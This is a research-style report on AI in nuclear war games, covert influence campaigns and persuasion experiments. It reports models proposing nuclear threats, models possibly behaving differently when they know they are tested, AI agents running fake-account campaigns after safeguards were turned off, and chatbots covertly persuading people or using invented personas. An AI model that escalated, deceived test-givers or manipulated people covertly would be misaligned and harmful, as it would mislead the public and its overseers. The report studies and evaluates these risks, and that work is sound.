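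Panda and Reddie object more broadly that war games exist to study human judgement, and a game between models provides data only about models. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about how Washington and Beijing would behave, but it is a weaker objection to using the games to decide which model an army should avoid.

Nothing real is at stake in these games. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis, and that models may lack anything like it. But human players aren't in danger in a war game either, so it is fairer to compare models with people playing the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues did. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences, but the models may not have treated them as real.

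Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, so a model would most likely advise a person who could refuse. None of these games measured what a person did with the advice, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The closest evidence is the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, but its West Point cadets were identifying aircraft, not managing a crisis. Even if a model never persuaded anyone to launch, regularly including a nuclear threat among the options could lead officials to see such threats as normal.

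### What comparisons can still reveal

These objections apply much less to differences between models playing under the same rules. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, a 16-turn game between Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash reached threats against cities. Both games had the same rules, so rules that reward escalation can't explain the difference. Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs, and 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation.

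*The Prompt War* (2025) argues that long games between models are too complicated to isolate causes. It instead varies seven details in the same short text and runs each version 100 times. But short tests leave out reputation and mistrust, which built up over many turns in Payne's games and led opponents to misread GPT-5.2. Evaluators therefore need short tests to find causes and long games to find behaviour that appears only under pressure.

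### What a test before release would need

A useful test would give the model the same instructions, documents and tools an army would give it. It would repeat every prompt, shuffle the order of the options, allow answers that aren't listed and use every language the model's users work in. It would run each scenario with and without a deadline. Accidents could make an action milder as well as more severe, and a well-timed concession would sometimes lead to a better outcome. The results would list the rarest and worst actions separately from the averages.

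Human comparison groups are just as important, because without them nobody can tell whether a 20 per cent rate of nuclear threats is reckless or close to what experienced officers would recommend. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, partly because experts can disagree so starkly that a small group wouldn't be enough. Measuring that disagreement would make the models' answers easier to interpret. If officers split evenly on a scenario, a model's mixed answers may reflect a hard question. But a model that proposes a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers gives clear cause for concern if nearly all officers reject one.

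The most informative test would give the model's advice to real officers. Researchers could randomly assign officers to work alone, with a human analyst or with the model, and compare their decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of officers recommend an attack when working alone and 26 per cent when working with the model. The model would then have raised the share by 6 percentage points, regardless of how it behaves when it plays the game itself. Officers might also ignore the model's aggressive suggestions, or a model that advises restraint might make them more cautious.

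Such a study would be hard to run because it would need about 770 officers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 6 points, if each officer made one decision. Each group would be more than three times the size of Kahn and colleagues' whole sample of cadets. Researchers could recruit fewer officers by having each one judge several crises or by looking only for larger effects, but a null result from a few dozen officers would provide little reassurance.

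## How does AI change the running of an influence campaign?

The audience of an influence operation usually doesn't know who is addressing it, and hiding the source takes a lot of work. Someone has to study the audience, invent believable people and publications, write in their voices and track what succeeds. Language models can now do much of this, and in 2026 reporters described campaigns in which AI agents did nearly all of it. But the widest-reaching campaign OpenAI has found relied mostly on people, and text that is easy to produce may still go unread.

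### The stages of a campaign

The table divides a campaign into seven stages. Real campaigns often run several at once.

| Stage | What people used to do | What a language model does | What an agent can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an audience | Read forums and polls | Summarises grievances and suggests groups | Collects posts and sorts users into groups |
| Inventing personas and outlets | Write biographies, build websites | Supplies names, life stories and articles | Builds a site and keeps each persona consistent |
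| Producing content | Hire writers and translators | Drafts, translates and rewords | Writes new material as the news changes |
| Opening accounts | Register accounts by hand or buy them | Writes code that automates logins | Registers accounts and fills in profiles |
| Posting and replying | Type each reply or schedule posts | Drafts replies for a person to post | Picks conversations and joins them |
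| Measuring results | Count likes in a spreadsheet | Turns the figures into a report | Gathers figures and compares messages |
| Adapting | Hold a meeting, issue new orders | Suggests new wording | Changes messages or targets |

The last column is better documented for some stages than for others. Reporters have described agents in real campaigns opening accounts, posting and coordinating messages. For the remaining stages, the evidence is mostly simulations and a general statement by US officials that agents handled everything.

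It is hard for outsiders to see how campaigns choose an audience. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to use generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to a Lawfare podcast, the documents describe a system that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Internal documents can describe systems a company hopes to build as well as those it already has working, so they are better evidence of what it intends than of what it can do.

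Operators who need an institution can also assemble one from other people's names and work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. Much of the academic work on the site appears to be copied. The operators asked ChatGPT for social media posts, so they seem to have used AI to promote the institute rather than to write its scholarship.

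AI most clearly saves work in writing. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that adopted generative AI. According to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on the risks for African countries, the site published more articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. AI saves less work in languages that models handle badly. Schroeder and colleagues note that models perform much worse in many African languages than in English, which can make fake personas easier to spot. But automated moderation is weaker in those languages for the same reason, and an attacker can pay a local person to correct the text.

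Operators also use models for the routine work of running many accounts. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one group asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a group linked to the Russian network Rybar that generated batches of short comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram under accounts that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world.

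Much of what outsiders know about how campaigns measure results comes from operators who used ChatGPT for paperwork. One user associated with Chinese law enforcement had it edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI inferred from these reports that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers. The same user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it.

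### Fake journalists and a front research centre

OpenAI rates influence campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. A 1 means activity on a single platform with no sign of spreading. OpenAI gave that rating to a group of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been breached. Most of the accounts' posts drew little or no visible reaction. Few campaigns score above 2, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI gave a 5 to a Russian campaign and a 4 to an Iranian one, and described both in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

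The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American research platform whose leader didn't exist. They recruited local researchers, who apparently thought the job was genuine and produced most of the centre's original material. The operators also spread fakes, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released an audio clip in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to shut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

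The operators' widest-reaching deception involved school events. They wrote that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet took up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

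AI played a small part in this campaign. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes made up a minority of their work. They took credit for events they hadn't caused, so their own accounts of success deserve little trust. Posing as a school authority doesn't require a language model. The rating of 5 therefore describes the campaign's reach, and the uplift from AI was probably modest.

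The Iranian operators gained more from the model. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to help polish long articles and write pitches to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, or six to seven a month. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets.

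Nobody knows how many people read the articles. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but a follower doesn't see everything a page publishes. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without an editor's review. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. In the campaigns it investigated for the report, OpenAI found that false stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

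These cases are a skewed sample because OpenAI mainly sees activity on its own services. A campaign run entirely on an open-weight model leaves no trace on those services unless someone pastes its documents into ChatGPT, as the Chinese user did.

### Campaigns run by agents

In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (The New York Times, September 2026) report that groups in Iran, China and Israel ran influence campaigns using agents built on open-weight Chinese models, in most cases after turning off the safeguards. Hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. The reporters called the campaigns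 crude.

The most detailed figures concern IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, IntelEye used the Chinese model DeepSeek to operate about 1,000 fake accounts before the Israeli elections, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. The company says it doesn't run influence campaigns and that this was defensive research into how people could misuse weakly protected models. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but also with an attempt to inflame an argument.

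IntelEye's co-founder said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and the agents' comments had not been very successful. A company accused of manipulation has a reason to play down its results. Still, if nine in ten purchased accounts did not work, usable accounts remain scarce even when the labour to run them costs almost nothing.

AI agents save the labour of running fake accounts by hand. Suppose that 300 employees each run ten fake accounts, for a total of 3,000. If agents do the typing and one employee can supervise 500 accounts, six people could run the same network. A small company or party that could never have hired 300 people gains far more from this than a government that already employs hundreds of propagandists and may not need it.

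### How a swarm differs from ordinary bots

A traditional bot repeats slogans or reposts messages that somebody else wrote. Platforms can detect a network of such bots from duplicated text, regular posting times or shared technical traces. Researchers use the word "swarm" for a group of AI agents that behaves more like a community. Schroeder and colleagues list five properties, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree:

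- Multiplicity: there are several agents or personas.
- Coordination: their actions serve a shared objective.
- Persistence: each keeps an identity, a memory or a role over time.
- Adaptation: they change their behaviour in response to reactions or events.
- Collective agency: together they divide up tasks and revise tactics with less human direction than a conventional campaign needs.

Suppose a government announces a fuel tax. A network of conventional bots would post the same slogan 5,000 times. In a swarm of AI agents, one that has chatted about fishing for months would complain that it can no longer afford to take the boat out. A second agent, posing as a nurse, would ask whether the tax really applies to boats, and a third would answer with a misleading link. If anglers respond and nurses don't, more agents would join the fishing groups. No single post looks suspicious, and a reader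 may conclude that ordinary people everywhere are angry about the tax.

Schroeder and colleagues describe four levels of AI-enabled campaigns. At the first level, people use AI to produce content. At the second, they direct a set of distinct synthetic personas. At the third, AI agents adjust messages and targets across accounts with less supervision. At the fourth, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals, for example by deciding to discredit a local newspaper before attacking a tax. A flood of AI-written posts is not enough to make a swarm, and neither is one person using a chatbot to manage 50 accounts.

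Schroeder and colleagues wrote in October 2026, a month after the Times investigation, that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. This is compatible with the Times's account, because an agent can carry out every stage of a campaign while a person still sets its aim, chooses the topics and decides when to stop. The agents in the September campaigns showed multiplicity and coordination by opening accounts and coordinating posts, but public reports include little about whether they kept convincing identities for months or changed tactics when people ignored them. The campaigns probably belong between the second and third levels. Hundreds of agents and IntelEye's 1,000 accounts are also few on platforms with hundreds of millions of users.

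Influence campaigns may already be more advanced than the evidence shows, because a well-made swarm would be harder to find than a crude one. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that malicious actors had built AI into automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content with little human involvement. That description comes close to the third level.

Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine AI and people to be the more immediate danger. AI writes 50 versions of a message. Real people, such as activists, influencers or emigrants with a following at home, then choose one, edit it and post it under their own names. They have local knowledge and credibility that AI agents lack. Because the accounts are genuine, the campaign can also pass for a grassroots movement.

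### A campaign in a simulator

Outside researchers rarely have the data to follow a campaign from plan to effect, so some simulate them. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social media platform on which language models play both ordinary users and covert operators. A separate manager program monitors the campaign and sends the operators private instructions. The campaign has ten phases, including studying the population, designing narratives, passing material through intermediaries and adapting the plan.

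Each civilian has a number from 0 to 10 for each belief, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encounters a post, another language model judges whether it is relevant, which way it points and how persuasive it is. A fixed rule then changes the number:

change in belief = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

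With invented values of 0.5, 0.6, 1, 1, 0.1, −1 and 0.8, the change is −0.024, so a civilian's trust in institutions drops from 6 to 5.976. The repetition weight falls each time the same civilian sees the same post, down to a set minimum.

To isolate the effect of the campaign, Olejnik and colleagues ran every simulation with and without the operators:

lift = average change with operators − average change without them

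If a campaign aims to lower a belief, the sign is reversed so that a positive lift always means success. The main experiments used 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, in 13 matched pairs of runs for each campaign. One campaign to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects achieved a lift of 0.13 for each. Another to lower trust in public institutions achieved 0.34. A larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators tested only whether the software works at that size.

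All three lifts were statistically significant, which shows only that the simulator produces them reliably. The researchers chose the rule that turns posts into changed beliefs and set its update rate. Doubling that rate would roughly double the measured movement without any change in real people. Real people can also laugh at a post, scroll past it or trust its target more because of a clumsy attack, and the rule includes these reactions only as far as its designers built them in. The judge is also a language model, and nobody has checked its readings against human reactions in these runs.

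The simulated campaign also had one operator for every ten civilians, and about half the civilians had contact with an operator. A campaign aimed at a country with 10 million social media users would need a million working accounts to match that ratio. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

The simulator is more useful for tracing how a campaign works. It records separately whether a post exists, whether anyone could see it, whether a civilian encountered it and whether a belief changed. Investigators of real campaigns can seldom separate these steps. In one result, trust in Russia and support for eating insects moved by the same amount, but about 2.9 per cent of the civilian posts measured at the end were about Russia and 1.0 per cent were about eating insects. An analyst who estimated the campaign's effect from how much people talked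 about each topic would have thought the Russia half was nearly three times as successful as the insect half.

### When chatbots repeat the story

A campaign can also reach people through the AI models they consult. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Midterms*, which draws on tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods.

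The chatbots were vulnerable because the story was new and nobody had yet published a reliable account of it, a situation that researchers call a data void. A chatbot that searched for the accusation would find mainly pages repeating it. AI Overview also cited sources that did not mention the accusation. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots.

Jessica Brandt, the article's author and a former US intelligence official, argues that a chatbot's answer carries more authority than a post and helps a falsehood reach a much broader audience. The first claim is plausible, but the second has less support because no one has published how many users received the false answer. The chatbots also gave that answer when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. A voter who asks that has probably already heard the rumour, so in this case chatbots may have done more to confirm the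 story than to spread it.

Other campaigns appear to target chatbots deliberately. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites in 14 US states, which researchers believe is meant to make chatbots favour certain candidates. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) reports that a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that published more than 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week. Seven invented Iranian journalists took more than a year to publish about as many articles, but they had to interest editors and readers, whereas reports meant for chatbots don't need human readers.

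Planted text can affect a chatbot in two ways. A chatbot that searches the web can find it within hours, which is the more likely explanation for the Talarico answers. The text can also end up in the training data for later models, which is slower but may have a longer-lasting effect. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training on such material can make open-weight models more favourable to Chinese institutions and leaders.

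### Cheaper production and greater influence

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. It helps to think of a campaign's influence as a product:

influence = number of messages × people reached per message × average change per person

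AI clearly raises the first term. OpenAI found that some posts from a single AI-generated batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the text. If a typical post from an unknown account gets five views, a campaign would need 170,000 posts to match the Talarico video's first-day views. An agent could write that many, but the platform might well notice them.

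The savings from AI-written text are limited by how much a campaign spends on writing. Suppose a campaign costs $100,000, of which $30,000 pays for writing and the rest for accounts, advertising and staff. A model that cuts the cost of writing by 90 per cent reduces the total by only 27 per cent. AI agents could save more because they also run the accounts, but they can't make a newspaper's readers trust an unknown author.

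Lower costs may change who runs campaigns more than how well each one works. OpenAI took part in an early forecast that language models would bring influence operations within reach of new actors and favour propagandists for hire. Several cases from 2026 fit that forecast. IntelEye and the creator of the Hanover Institute are private firms, and OpenAI thought the Iranian network looked like the work of a commercial contractor. More campaigns could increase total influence even if most of them fail.

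The last term in the product assumes that a campaign wants to change minds. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, write that Russian operations now rarely try to do this and instead try to change what people talk about. Linvill and colleagues at Clemson tested how well this works by following Storm-1516's invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. A voter who looks up a false scandal and rejects it still spends time on the scandal instead of the war, but an experiment that measures only belief would record no effect.

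## How persuasive are AI models outside the laboratory?

The effect of an influence campaign depends on how many people it reaches and how much it changes each person's views. Most experiments measure only the change in views, by paying people to talk with a chatbot for a few minutes. In those conditions, leading models now change people's views more than expert human persuaders do. In everyday life, few people have such conversations, a chatbot that hides its aim has very little effect, and most of the change wears off within months.

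### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, funded the work. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a language model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

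The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much more the models shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
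| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics for everyone, and the best of them could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people who argued for a proposal in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the group.

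### Why more text helps

The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap, partly by giving debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, check which of their own conversations had worked, and see what the AI would have written instead. The debaters then made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

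The researchers also made some models wait about 92 seconds before replying and write only about 55 words. Under these constraints, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points.

This suggests that the models win mainly by supplying more information. If they had won by choosing better arguments or being warmer, some of the lead should have remained, because a short, slow message can still be well chosen or warm. Participants' ratings of the slowed models fell most for argument strength and for how much participants felt they had learned, by about 12 points each out of 100, while ratings for feeling understood fell by about 7. The number of checkable claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per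 cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

The experiment doesn't show how the extra information affects persuasion. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or a long list may simply look convincing. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so they can't tell which mattered more. The slowed models were about as persuasive as the coached debaters, but they still wrote more (about 350 words per conversation against about 280) because they kept people talking for more turns.

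Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. This blurs the line between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, and manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning, because a participant can reason carefully about invented statistics.

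### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not predict larger donations. The canvassers may also have been at a disadvantage if they were more used to speaking than typing. Still, the result shows that the models' advantage extends beyond what people say in a survey.

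Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The remaining 1.9 points make it less likely that participants had only been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But a campaign that talks to a voter in January would probably lose most of the effect by November.

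### Comparisons with political adverts

Campaigns can already persuade people with adverts, so the models' advantage over adverts matters as much as their advantage over debaters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. In one comparison, participants either watched a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges, or discussed the idea with a chatbot. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

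In a second comparison, about the minimum wage, the chatbots were also more persuasive, by 13.6 points to 5.9. This result is less reliable because the video failed to play, so the researchers adapted a figure from an earlier study. Both comparisons are between one conversation and one advert, although a conversation takes far more of a person's time. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

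Chen and colleagues also compared telling models simply to persuade with telling them to persuade using facts and evidence. The second instruction slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. This complicates the idea that information fully explains a model's persuasiveness. It doesn't refute the findings of Hackenburg and colleagues, because asking for information may not produce more claims, or may make a model dull to talk to. But a campaign can't rely on the same prompt to work with every model.

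It might be harder to change people's minds about candidates than about policies. Lin and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature* paper by having people talk with a chatbot that supported a leading candidate during the American, Canadian and Polish election campaigns. According to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video adverts do, and most of the effect again came from relevant facts. Chen and colleagues note that the advert figures came from earlier experiments with different participants, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can affect people's choice of candidate in a real campaign, although the researchers arranged the conversations.

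### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. The first group kept the normal chatbot for eight weeks. The second group's chatbot argued against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The third group also kept the normal chatbot for that period, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

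Someone in the hidden-persuasion group might have asked for help with a household budget and received advice along with a sentence about how a basic income would steady their finances. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money.

Hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). This effect is so small that its 95 per cent confidence interval reaches zero. The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a five-point scale of agreement, the shifts were 0.05 points for hidden persuasion and 0.49 for open persuasion. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, open persuasion would have moved 21 per cent of voters to the chatbot's side, and hidden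 persuasion about 1 per cent.

One reason is that participants rarely encountered the message. Only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had done so after five weeks, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

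Even among people who heard the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect of a hidden attempt was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The chatbot typically devoted 54 words to basic income in a hidden attempt and 212 in an open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered more natural openings later received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, but their views changed no more.

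Timing probably explains some of the tenfold difference between the effects of the open conversation and the hidden message. The researchers measured the conversation's effect immediately, but people could have received the hidden message weeks before the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening for the message in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This estimate is less reliable than the main result because the researchers chose the comparison afterwards and because who had an opening depended on what people happened to discuss.

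Users rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased than the normal one and were 0.113 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. For the company, this loss of goodwill would have outweighed the gain in persuasion.

The experiment is most relevant to a company that quietly changes its own chatbot's instructions. Such a company could train a model specifically to persuade, which the researchers didn't do. A foreign operator with fake accounts can't change ChatGPT's instructions, but also has to find a natural moment to bring up politics.

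### How many people will talk to a bot

The average effect of a campaign on everyone it contacts can be estimated with a simple product:

average shift = share who agree to talk × shift per conversation

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models' immediate effect on the people who were later surveyed again was 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. Assuming that 1 per cent of the people contacted have a real conversation and each shifts by that much, the average shift among everyone contacted is 0.01 × 12.9, or 0.13 points. To move the average by one point, almost 8 per cent would need to have such a conversation.

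There is some evidence about what share of people engage with AI persuasion outside the laboratory. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections who texted voters using chatbots, which can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites CBS News for one campaign's report that 1.7 per cent of targeted voters responded, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At the lower figure, 0.17 per cent of targeted voters engaged for that long.

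The table applies the formula to these rates. The last column uses the 1.9 points that remained after five to ten months.

| Share who talk | Average shift at once (points) | Average shift months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17% (long exchanges, low estimate) | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 1% (assumed) | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.7% (any response) | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 10% (hypothetical) | 1.29 | 0.19 |

The share of real conversations in that campaign was probably between 0.17 and 1.7 per cent. The higher figure includes replies as short as "who is this?", while the lower one uses a threshold of an hour, which is stricter than the 14 minutes of the experiments. Both figures come from a single campaign, and another with a better-known candidate might do better.

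The formula also assumes that voters who reply to a bot are as easy to persuade as people paid to take part in a study. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be unusually interested in politics and therefore harder to persuade. A higher score on an agreement scale also may not change someone's vote, since a person can go from 20 to 33 and still vote against a proposal.

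Simon cites an estimate that persuasion by a language model costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating the messages costs almost nothing, but campaigns still have to pay to get people's attention, so the saving is only about a quarter to a half.

### The sceptics' case

Simon and Tadepalli both argue that it is hard to get somebody to listen, a problem that experiments avoid because participants have agreed to read long messages full of facts. A voter can delete a text without opening it. Simon thinks that changing a view somebody already holds is harder still. Many people may also never bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which, five weeks before the midterms, elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude.

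Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence because most of that money bought adverts that AI had helped to make, not long conversations with a chatbot, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. A four-point polling error would also hide an average shift of 0.13 points, so election results can rule out a huge effect but not a small one.

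His argument about influence operations is partly out of date. He relies on OpenAI's first report, from 2024, in which none of five campaigns scored above 2 on its scale of reach. The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026 scored higher, but the Russian one relied mostly on people, so its score doesn't show that AI had become more persuasive.

Linch's best guess is that current AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and winning attention. He gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world than to the experiments. That is reasonable for open campaigns, whose results people can see, but harder to defend for covert ones, because a successful operation might leave few traces.

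Linch also suggests that experiments could understate what models can do because researchers have to behave ethically. In an unauthorised study on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments written by GPT-4o. Some comments were presented as coming from invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. By Linch's account, the model changed minds more often than about 98 per cent of the forum's users, whereas its written arguments had ranked at about the 78th percentile in an internal test at OpenAI. The two tests differ in other ways too, so lying may not explain the gap. Everyone on the forum had also asked for an argument, and Simon and Tadepalli say this willingness to listen is missing elsewhere.

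NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that people who sell campaign texts are also divided, with some expecting AI to revolutionise campaigning and others seeing texts as a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

### Small audiences and long relationships

A low average matters less to a campaign that needs only a few people. Suppose a candidate texts 20,000 undecided voters, 1.7 per cent of them talk to the bot, and the conversations win over 21 per cent of those, the same share as the open conversation about basic income did. The candidate would gain about 71 supporters, which is enough only in a nearly tied race. A real candidate would probably gain fewer because people have firmer views about parties than about basic income.

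An influence operation can choose an even smaller audience. The Iranian operators who invented seven journalists had to convince editors at only about a dozen outlets, and each editor could put an article in front of thousands of readers. Editors read pitches as part of their job, so they are much more likely to pay attention than voters who receive a text. None of these experiments measured this kind of persuasion. Tailoring the message to each person, by contrast, seems to add little. Simon describes an earlier study of more than 42,000 people in which using facts increased models' persuasiveness much more than adapting arguments to a person's attitudes and background did.

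A long relationship could also make a model more persuasive. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments talked to strangers, and the researchers note that messages between friends can be unusually effective. An AI agent that chats with someone about fishing for months before mentioning a fuel tax might have some of a friend's influence. Repeated conversations could also renew an effect that would otherwise fade.

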